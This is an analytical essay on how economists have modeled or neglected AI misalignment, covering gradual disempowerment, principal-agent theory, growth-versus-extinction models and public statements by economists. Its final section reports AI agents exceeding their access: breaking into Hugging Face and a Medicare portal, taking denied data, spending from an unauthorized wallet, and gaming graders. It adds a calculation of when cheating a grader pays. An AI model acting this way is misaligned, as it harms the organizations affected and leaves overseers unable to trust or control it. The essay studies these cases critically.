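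How serious this is depends on the size of the penalty and on whether governments remove it. If the law required every firm to make the same checks, the price would rise and the careful firm would survive. Davidson also doubts that mild misalignment could last. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, could work on the problem for years while the economy changed. If they failed, they might be sabotaging the work, which would mean an ordinary AI takeover attempt, or they might just lack the motivation to help. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this lack of motivation and try to correct it, though he allows that mild misalignment could still persist. He also concedes that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, in which case even that much research might not be enough.

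### Is handing over decisions bad?

*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly treats the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks that refusing to transfer them could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned, more capable AI could increase their effective control over events. Collins has argued for handing more decisions to AI, and notes that researchers have known since the 1950s that statistical predictions can beat human judgment in some fields. But Collins also sees how competition could extend this handover until no person is involved in any important decision.

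It is more useful to ask whether people can take decisions back than who makes them. A hospital that lets AI read its scans has given up little if it can switch to another system, or back to radiologists, when results get worse. But it can lose that option without noticing. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of automation" (1983), also on Collins's list, that when machines handle the routine cases, their operators get too little practice to deal with the exceptions. A hospital that hires no new radiologists for twenty years can still cancel its AI contract, but it will have nobody to read the scans.

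The same problem affects Davidson's suggestion that much of this work can wait. He reasons that a gradual danger gives people time to study it as it develops, with help from AI, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond. That is a fair reason to work on coups and takeovers first. But people would have to respond through votes, strikes, expertise and institutions, all of which the paper predicts they will be losing.

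### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario leaves out much of what societies do when technology threatens people. All its feedback loops make matters worse, and Jedlička objects that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers have already demanded rules on AI through their union. The next people to lose their jobs may be highly skilled professionals, who could be better at organizing than the textile workers.

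Resistance could also create new divisions. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, in conflict with people displaced by AI. He also expects countries to differ, since the European Union regulates more strictly than the United States and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies. A forecast of disempowerment could even frighten people into preventing it. Sahoo's (2026) simulation of the process, in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, also leaves out this kind of resistance, because its mechanisms only reinforce one another.

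Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly. They expect AI-powered surveillance and policing to let governments stop unrest before it becomes dangerous. They also argue that a country that restrains AI will fall behind, so the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Jedlička's historical examples don't refute this. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was directed against and that some futures may end in disempowerment after all. His examples show that resistance is likely, which Kulveit and colleagues underestimate, but they are much weaker evidence that it would succeed.

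A simple model shows why both sides could be right. Let x be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Losses make further losses easier at a rate r, and people push back with a strength s that shrinks as they lose influence. The yearly change in x is then

x · (r − s · (1 − x))

With r = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two forces balance when people have lost half their influence. If they have lost 30%, the bracket equals −0.04 and they start to recover. If they have lost 60%, it equals +0.02 and they keep losing influence. With the same people and technology, resistance that would succeed early fails later because people have already lost too much influence.

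The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured r or s for any real society. But the model shows what each side would need to establish. Jedlička is right that leaving out s makes decline look inevitable, but Kulveit's side also has a point that past resistance may be a poor guide if it relied on leverage that AI would remove. Strikes in 1926 and 2023 worked to the extent that employers needed the strikers. The paper's conclusion is therefore most doubtful where it calls disempowerment "permanent", because that requires people to pass the tipping point before they react strongly enough.

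### Two senses of "alignment"

The paper may reach its conclusion by changing what "alignment" means along the way. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) recommend asking what is aligned, and with what, whenever someone uses the word. In this scenario, there are at least three answers to that question.

| What is aligned | With what | In the scenario |
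|---|---|---|
| An AI system | The wishes of its developer or user | Mostly yes |
| An institution's AI | The institution's rules and interests | Yes |
| The economy, culture and the state | What people want, individually or collectively | Less and less |

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two senses of misalignment that people often confuse. An AI system may depart from a target somebody set in advance, or it may contribute to a harmful outcome. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, exactly as its users wished. If language models later did great harm, the AI that invented the Transformer would be misaligned only in the second sense. Großmann warns that if every bad outcome counts as misalignment, people can use it to explain any failure, and no evidence can count against that explanation.

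Davidson's claim that the scenario relies on misalignment can be made true by definition. If AI obeys its owners and humanity still loses control, someone can always say that the AI was not really aligned, but that gives engineers nothing to fix. *Gradual Disempowerment* has a similar weakness, since its phrase "misaligned economy" suggests a system with a purpose of its own, which an economy does not have. An economy consists of people and firms whose individual aims may be harmless, and they may together produce a result that nobody chose.

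One way to check whether the argument depends on an ambiguous word is to restate it without that word. AI systems do what their owners ask. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. AI ends that need, so institutions may come to serve people less. The argument still makes sense. Großmann states the general principle as "alignment does not compose", meaning that a system can turn out badly even if each part does what it is asked. In one experiment Großmann cites, organizations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed their ethical principles less well. Großmann admits that such experiments don't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they are weak evidence for the principle.

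The restated argument has a more modest conclusion than the paper's. Institutions may plausibly serve most people less, as Davidson largely accepts. But the conclusion that no human will keep control requires a further assumption: that AI serves its owners imperfectly but is too profitable to give up, that institutions have AI that answers to no person, or that rulers willingly hand over control to a successor. Each is possible, but the paper doesn't show that any is likely. The first would also involve misaligned AI in the ordinary sense.

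Each danger still makes the other worse. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Terrible governments have mostly stopped short of starving or killing a large part of their population, partly because they needed those people. A misaligned AI that depended on human workers would have the same reason for restraint, but automation would remove it. In the other direction, AI that served its owners slightly badly would do limited harm in a few offices, but much more if competition had put it in charge of most investment.

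Jha and colleagues classify gradual disempowerment as a social outcome, not a property of a model, so researchers could not rule it out by examining a single AI system. Even a sensible improvement, such as training AI to disagree with users who are wrong, can have opposing effects. It may protect people from manipulation, but it also gives the companies that train the AI more power over what people believe.

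An economist could model most of the scenario with machines that always obey and a government whose treatment of citizens depends on how much it needs them. Modeling the part where the owners lose control too would usually require machines that serve their owners imperfectly, and a reason for the owners to use them anyway.

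## What economists have written about misalignment

Since the 1970s, economists have modeled employers who hire workers even though those workers will serve them imperfectly. A salesperson on commission wants sales, while the employer also wants customers who come back. Economists use principal–agent theory to work out which contract would lead the agent (here, the salesperson) to do roughly what the principal (the employer) wants, and how much the principal loses because no contract does this perfectly.

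Much of the loss comes from paying for whatever is easy to measure. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who both later won the Nobel prize, showed why a school might do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week and, as the school asks, spends half of them on test preparation and half on creative problem-solving. Let the benefit to students be

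2 · √(hours on tests × hours on problem-solving)

which comes to 40. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher is now willing to work 50 hours, but every hour of problem-solving means a smaller bonus, so all 50 go to test preparation. Scores rise, and the benefit to students falls to zero. The school would have done better to leave the measurable task unrewarded.

### Contracts with gaps

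In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, applied this result to machines. Developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. If they reward speed as strongly as they can, they may get a fast but inconsiderate car, so it can be better to reward speed less. OpenAI ran into a simple version of the problem when it rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

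A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee everything and courts can't check everything. Developers who choose rewards for an AI system also overlook situations, and they don't yet know how to teach it some of their goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call badly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". An economist who applied contract theory to AI would expect misalignment, and would find it odd that computing power assigned to a task in a growth model simply completes it.

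Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI that can consult such outside norms. Today's language models have learned many of these norms from human writing, but a system can know a norm and still have no reason to follow it.

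They are more tentative about AI that plans ahead and resists correction. They suggest adapting the economist Michael Spence's explanation of why employers value degrees. An AI system whose aims match its user's loses little by asking for instructions, since the user would make the same choice it would. A misaligned system loses more, so its willingness to ask could reveal its aims. They note that such a system could cheat by asking often about matters where the answer makes no difference to it.

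Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who later worked on AI-enabled coups, reviewed the principal-agent literature in 2020 for lessons about AI risk. They found that it rarely deals with agents far more capable than their principals, and that it generally assumes somebody can enforce the contract. When a court can do so, most of these agents can do no worse than shirk or collect too much pay. The theory doesn't cover an AI system that could overpower the court.

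"Aligned with Whom?" (2022), by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, separates direct alignment, which is much the same as intent alignment, from social alignment, in which an AI system also takes account of its effects on everyone else. A directly aligned system can still harm outsiders, much as a profitable factory can pollute a river, and economists have long argued for regulating or taxing such harms. Korinek and Balwit treat a system that fails to do what its owner wants and one that serves a selfish owner as failures of the same kind of delegation, which weakens the claim that economists must choose between the two problems.

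### Theft instead of trade

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubted that economists' usual tools could control a superintelligence, because they work imperfectly even on people and a small imperfection could be fatal. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) therefore asks what such a system would choose to do if nobody could control it. He borrows a model of a "jungle" economy in which the stronger party can take everything the weaker one owns, so Byrnes's complaint that economists think of every encounter as a trade doesn't apply here. In this model, if an AI system that wants to make paperclips is stronger than any human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything.

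Gans then assumes that the paperclip maker can improve itself only by building specialists, and that to gain power it must build one whose goal is power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would want something else, so it would keep whatever it seized and take the paperclip maker's resources too. A paperclip maker able to foresee this would never switch the specialist on. It would have to buy its metal instead of seizing it, and its existence could not make people worse off.

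Gans grants that the danger returns if an AI system can improve itself while keeping its original goals. His result is also fragile when seizing resources would yield far more than trade. Suppose that trade would yield 100 paperclips and a successful seizure a million. A system that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would switch on the specialist if there were more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the specialist would hand over the proceeds. The paperclip maker might be much better at alignment than people are, so that threshold is low. Gans warns against complacency. Still, his model gives the machine an aim, a choice and a means of taking over, which an ordinary production function lacks.

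### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* includes misalignment in an economic model in a different way, as a probability that everybody dies. Jones asks how much of that risk is worth taking for faster growth, and the answer depends mostly on how quickly people get tired of being richer. He measures the well-being of a living person by

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

where c is consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and being dead counts as zero. The constant ū makes life worth living. The curvature γ determines how fast additional consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c, and well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer. When γ is above 1, it can never exceed ū. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of about $250,000 and $40,000.

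In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. With γ equal to 1, it rises so slowly that society should use the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption is 55 times higher and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. With γ equal to 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5, which is below the left-hand side's starting value, so society should not start using the AI.

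Jones also considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

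The 7.1% figure is surprising because it means turning down infinite wealth if it came with a one-in-ten chance of extinction. With γ equal to 2, ū is 7, so well-being today is 7 − 1 = 6, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If the economy would otherwise not grow, it would be worth accepting a one-in-seven risk of extinction for that gain. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half the gain anyway, after discounting for the delay, so the acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

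Medical progress changes the result because this ceiling doesn't limit its benefits. An AI system that halves the death rate gives people more years of life, the same thing extinction takes away. The difference is larger when the future gets more weight. With γ equal to 2, infinite consumption and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but rises to 91% if it halves the death rate. Some of that increase comes from counting the larger population that longer lives would produce, and not everyone regards a larger population as the same kind of benefit.

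People with different incomes would also disagree about the gamble. In the version with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, someone with γ equal to 2 would want to take the gamble if they consumed half the average, but would refuse it if they consumed twice the average. Because the model uses an average consumer, it leaves out the distributional question of who gets to decide for everyone.

Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up" and wants to show how the answer changes with the assumptions. He leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. He takes up how much to spend on safety in a later paper. Andrew Leigh reported in a 2026 lecture that the paper's baseline answer is more than 8% of GDP a year, even if people care only about themselves.

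The author plainly did not overlook misalignment. But the machine in the model has no aims, and the equations would be the same if the danger were a virus escaping from a laboratory. A government could use them to estimate how much avoiding a given risk is worth, but not to learn whether slower deployment, closer monitoring or different training would reduce it.

### After a takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further into how the disaster might happen. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. They calculate it from the chances that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making if it arrives (p₂), that it is misaligned if it takes over (p₃), and that it cannot correct its goals if they were right at first (p₄):

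p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

If the four chances were 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%, immediate misalignment would contribute 8 percentage points and later failures 3.2, for a total of 11.2%. Anyone who disagrees with the total can say which of the four numbers is wrong. For example, an economist who thinks AI will always be a tool would set the second chance, p₂, to zero.

Growiec and Prettner think a takeover is likely once AI can do every task, partly for economic reasons. Those tasks include managing companies and governing countries, and keeping people in those roles slows everything else down. Growiec and Prettner put growth at 1.75% a year with people in charge and 20–30% after a takeover. Competition therefore pushes people to hand over decisions, as in gradual disempowerment. A powerful system may also seek control for its own purposes.

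The outcomes after a takeover range from "cornucopia", in which AI serves people well forever, to several ways of dying. The system may pursue something people have no use for. Its goal may omit something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them, such as a new and irresistible drug. Rapid growth may build up dangers that the system fails to detect. The system may also stop working and leave people unable to run the machines that feed them.

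Even an AI system designed to benefit people needs a rule for combining their welfare. If it maximizes the total, it might favor an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximizes the average, it might keep the population small, by methods that could range from birth control to killing. If it considers only whoever is worst off, it would redistribute until everyone had the same. Economists have argued about these rules for generations, and this debate about distribution is also part of the alignment problem.

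Growiec and Prettner estimate that, with a curvature of 2, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, society should build such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. With logarithmic well-being, the limit is 45%. Jones's limits for a curvature of 2 were around 5–7%, several thousand times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, even though the two models are similar.

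The difference comes mostly from how rich people already are in each model. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at the consumption below which a person dies, and their formulas reproduce their tables only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone that rich has almost nothing to gain from more money. If people consumed $47,000 a year and needed $1,000 to survive, the ratio would be 47, and the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 1.2%. In Jones's version, well-being reaches zero at a seventh of today's consumption, so people have more to gain from getting richer. The one in 100,000 figure is therefore unreliable, though 1.2% is still well below the risk many AI researchers expect.

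Their estimates of what safety is worth are more robust. With logarithmic well-being, people in the fast-growing economy would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a ratio of 47, they would still give up about 75%. The 87.5% figure is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year, losing that much sets consumption back by only about seven years. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

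They leave out people who misuse AI and assume that a single system ends up making the decisions. Unlike most economists who model obedient machines, they tell readers what they have omitted and that the total danger is therefore greater than their estimate.

### How unusual these papers are

The people who write such papers know one another. Jones thanks Gans, Korinek, Davidson and the economist Philip Trammell for comments, and Growiec and Prettner thank Jones, Korinek and Trammell. In an online discussion, Growiec agreed that the economics of such advanced AI remains a "niche topic", but he thought "less than a dozen" was too low a count of the people working on it. He wrote elsewhere that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be "a tool in people's hands".

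Growiec is not neutral, since he calls himself a "doomer", supports a pause in the race to AGI, and has had trouble getting referees to accept this kind of work. Jones's paper is evidence against the strongest version of his complaint, because Jones published it in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a prominent journal, but it also fits a milder version. Jones was already a leading growth theorist, and he added a chance of death to a standard utility function, which is the kind of small modification that Growiec says editors accept. Growiec's own 2024 article on existential risk dealt with less familiar questions, such as whether spending on existential risk is fair to today's poor, and he published it in the much less prominent *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*.

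Andrew Leigh gave another explanation for the neglect in his lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. Economists are used to losses that people recover from. Output rebounds after a recession or a war, and policymakers can repeal a bad law. Extinction ends everything that would have followed, and there is no long series of past cases from which to estimate its probability.

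Leigh thinks economics is well suited to explaining why societies do so little about extinction risk. A firm that builds a more capable AI system keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of a safer one go largely to its rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Markets will therefore produce too much dangerous capability and too little protection against it. He wants governments to assess how any powerful new technology affects the yearly chance of extinction, as well as jobs and growth.

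Leigh describes misalignment at length, including systems that seek power or resist being shut down, and then warns that a government or company with superintelligence could escape every normal check. He evidently takes both dangers seriously. His complaint that economists have said "relatively little" is about right, though his lecture draws on a fair amount of earlier economics, including work by Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner on how growth can create existential risks and also pay for protection against them.

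### What economists emphasize in public

In July 2026 hundreds of economists issued a statement on AI called "We Must Act Now", organized by Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints it in full. The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The only risk it names is "large-scale job displacement". It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI in a direction that complements people and benefits society.

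The statement doesn't mention misalignment, loss of control or extinction. Its terms "risks" and "guardrails" could cover them, and a statement about the economy need not list every danger. But it predicts a change larger than the Industrial Revolution and gives jobs as the example. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023) notes that the public statement hundreds of AI professors signed in 2023 was about the risk of extinction.

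The comments that the organizers released with the statement have the same emphasis. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Brynjolfsson hopes for prosperity "for the many, not just the few", Agrawal warns of concentrated wealth, and Acemoglu wants AI to benefit workers and society. None of the six people quoted mentions machines with aims of their own. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time and Cunningham was working at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, so both almost certainly knew about the issue. Even the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, kept to economics, warning in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) against "leaving most citizens behind".

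The need for agreement explains some of this. The statement began with more than 200 signatures, including those of 16 Nobel laureates, and had nearly 2,000 within days. Axios attributes the breadth of support to a text that was "tight and vague". Many of the signatories would probably not have signed if it had included a sentence about extinction. But if so, many prominent economists either doubt that AI could cause extinction or don't want to say publicly that it might.

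The economist John Cochrane rejected even the mild version because he thought policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He noted that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. His argument is about the competence of governments and would also apply to misalignment, but it is weaker there because extinction, unlike a bad regulation, can't be reversed.

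Two months later, a publication aimed at economists did discuss extinction. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, known for polling prominent economists, published a column by Duncan Weldon after some current and former Anthropic employees had talked openly about AI wiping out the human race. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opens with that possibility and with p(doom). In the second paragraph, Weldon writes that cynics might suspect the companies of exaggerating their technology's power before selling shares, then moves on to other risks "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not".

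Weldon's concerns are overvalued shares, complicated financing and an economy that depends heavily on AI investment, all reasonable for a column about markets. He cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that such investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. His remark about selling shares is a reason to distrust some of the people giving the warning, but not to think the warning is false, since academics with nothing to sell have given it too.

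Surveys don't show whether economists in general think this way, because researchers tend to ask economists about growth and jobs, and AI researchers about extinction. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI and employment. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Leigh reports that the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Nobody seems to have asked large samples of both professions the same question about misalignment.

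Without such a survey, the best evidence is anecdotal. Cunningham, who has worked in both fields, expected economist friends to ask why anyone would waste time on ideas that are obviously wrong, and AI friends to ask the same about ideas that are obviously right. Cunningham also quotes the economist John Horton, who doubts that economists have much insight into "very big picture stuff" and recalls that many of the best economists badly misjudged the Soviet Union's future. That doubt is an honest reason for an economist not to write about extinction, but it also applies to wages after AGI, which economists have been more willing to write about.

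### A partial omission

Economists have paid some attention to misalignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, Gans, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner all wrote about it, mostly before the recent wave of papers on the economy after AGI. Some economists also put it first when advising colleagues. For example, Siegmann's guide for economists lists the difficulty of controlling AI as the first risk, ahead of concentrated power, misuse and jobs.

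More often, economists mention misalignment late or not at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), an outline for a talk, lists growth and labor's share of income before "Catastrophic risks from A.I.?" A larger gap is that economists have mostly modeled the aims of AI systems separately from wages and ownership. Growiec and Prettner come closest to combining them, but their model has one representative consumer and no conflict between owners and workers. As a result, very little has been written about who would get the income from AI that serves its owners badly.

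Pascual Restrepo and Trammell both knew about the danger of misalignment but wrote about an economy without it, so ignorance doesn't explain this gap. Jones thanks Restrepo for comments on *The A.I. Dilemma* in 2023. Two years later, Restrepo finished a chapter on AGI that does not discuss whether AGI would act as people intend. Trammell wrote about existential risk and also wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Kulveit criticizes for assuming that AI serves its owners. They may have had good reasons, such as wanting to study one problem at a time, but a reader who sees only the work on wages and wealth could easily conclude that economists had considered that question and found nothing to worry about.

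## Whether AI systems stay tools or act on their own

Economists who model wages after AGI usually assume that machines do the work their owners give them. Gans (2025), in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, summarizes the standard model of automation in a few lecture slides. Robots in this model can do any task, but which tasks they do depends only on cost. They do those for which their opportunity cost is lower than people's.

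If AI stays weak, the assumption that it will obey does little harm, because a weak system that disobeys can't do much damage. So it matters how capable economists expect AI to become. Acemoglu's is the best-known low forecast.

### An estimate of 0.55%

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to raise total factor productivity, the A in the textbook equation, by about 0.55% over a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. The gain in GDP would be somewhat larger, at 1% to 1.5%. A Chinese profile of Acemoglu, Chao News's *What Has AI Brought to the Human World?* (2026), explains how he gets such a small number:

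productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

A 15% saving on 5% of tasks gives a gain of 0.75%. Acemoglu's unrounded figures give 0.71%, which he treats as an upper limit. He then lowers the estimate to 0.55% because most of the savings that researchers have measured come from easy tasks, which have a clear structure and an answer somebody can check. He expects AI to help less where work depends on context and nobody can objectively check whether the result is right.

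The formula is reasonable for modest changes, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the two inputs. If AI could profitably take over 30% of tasks and cut their cost by 40%, the formula would give 12%, or more than a percentage point a year.

Acemoglu also assumed in 2024 that no fundamentally new AI technique would matter within ten years, an assumption that has held up badly. He now writes that AI companies retrain their models on coding, legal work and advanced mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Such training had little to do with the chatbots behind his 2024 figures. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

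A proof is an easy task in Acemoglu's sense, even if people find it hard, because a computer can check every step. He could accept that AI has transformed mathematics and still expect it to help little with running a hospital ward. He told Fortune in June that current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas. In Lichtenberg's August interview, he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and noted that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed.

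His assumption about slow adoption has held up better. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay translated by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He recalls that a speech-recognition program was 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got almost nothing from the technology for two decades. He blames corporate takeovers, poor marketing and incompatible software.

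Official statistics can't yet settle the matter. An extra 1% to 1.5% of GDP over a decade adds at most 0.15 percentage points a year to growth. American productivity growth over the past year exceeded its long-run average by more than that, but it often varies by a full point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

Forecasters disagree much more about capability than they did when Acemoglu made his estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation,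 and about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities produces systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Acemoglu's ten years end in 2034, and Erdil's median forecast puts full automation later than that, so Acemoglu could be right that it won't arrive within the decade. His central estimate of 0.55% is harder to defend. Anyone who accepts Erdil's forecast has to allow for a 20% chance that the figure is far too low, and Erdil expects slower progress than many other forecasters do. An economist can still expect slow growth, but should no longer leave out how AI systems behave by assuming they will be too weak to matter.

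### What AI agents did in 2026

AI systems don't need to be AGI to act without permission. In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for such incidents. By mid-October it listed 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

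In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that it had been denied access to. In another, an agent paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. Both agents raised the question of whether the action was ethical in the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and both went ahead. The agent with the wallet reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

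Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI also often found out late. In mid-October it disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. It confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had seen early signs of agents misusing the internet before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the industry had no clear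 standard for reporting such behavior.

The 19 cases are probably a small part of the total. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Calculating a rate from these counts would also require the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, which must be very large.

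The problem also occurs at more than one company and outside tests that researchers design to provoke bad behavior. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes such tests. It includes 24 publicly documented incidents, most of which probably happened during real use, and 21 of those come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. Public descriptions are often too brief to interpret with confidence, according to the catalog.

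Google reported better results from tests of the kind the catalog excludes. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring when testers gave it tempting opportunities, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The sabotage result is reassuring only to the extent that the model didn't recognize the tests, and Bengio and colleagues had already reported that AI systems increasingly behave differently when tested.

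In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, security expert Schneier (2026) distinguishes people who hack AI, people who use AI to hack, and AI systems that hack "on their own, not even maliciously". He considers the last potentially the most destabilizing and thinks it will become more common even without a major breakthrough in AI.

### Acemoglu's explanation

The incidents led Acemoglu to write about machines that do things nobody wanted. In his September 2026 essay *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he attributes the incidents to "distorted intelligence". Companies want models that are good at particular tasks, so they reward them for scoring well on some measure, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed. Every such measure is imperfect, and a model trained hard enough on it will learn to cheat, flatter or hide its mistakes.

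He suspects the companies make this worse by retraining the whole model for each new skill instead of building separate systems for separate jobs. Each round of retraining may fit the model too closely to one measure and distort its behavior elsewhere, though he grants that nobody can be certain of this. The result would be "a brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more often as people demand more of it.

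The Hugging Face agents fit the first part of this explanation well. In some of their reasoning, they acknowledged that breaking into an outside company was beyond the scope of the assignment, but noted that the task was impossible otherwise and that other agents were doing it too. Anthropic similarly attributed its own agents' break-ins to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. Forlini also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's training probably rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it.

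A small calculation shows why impossible tasks are especially dangerous. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. An honest attempt passes with probability h, and the grader misses cheating with probability q. Cheating earns more on average when

q > h

If honest attempts succeed half the time, the grader has to miss more than half of the cheating before cheating pays. If the task is impossible, h is zero, and cheating pays even if the grader catches 99% of it. Subtracting a penalty P for detected cheating changes the condition to

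q − (1 − q) · P > h

With the penalty P set to 4, cheating on an impossible task benefits the agent only if the grader misses more than 80% of such cheating. OpenAI's grader on the hospital-data task marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, so the penalty was far from reliable.

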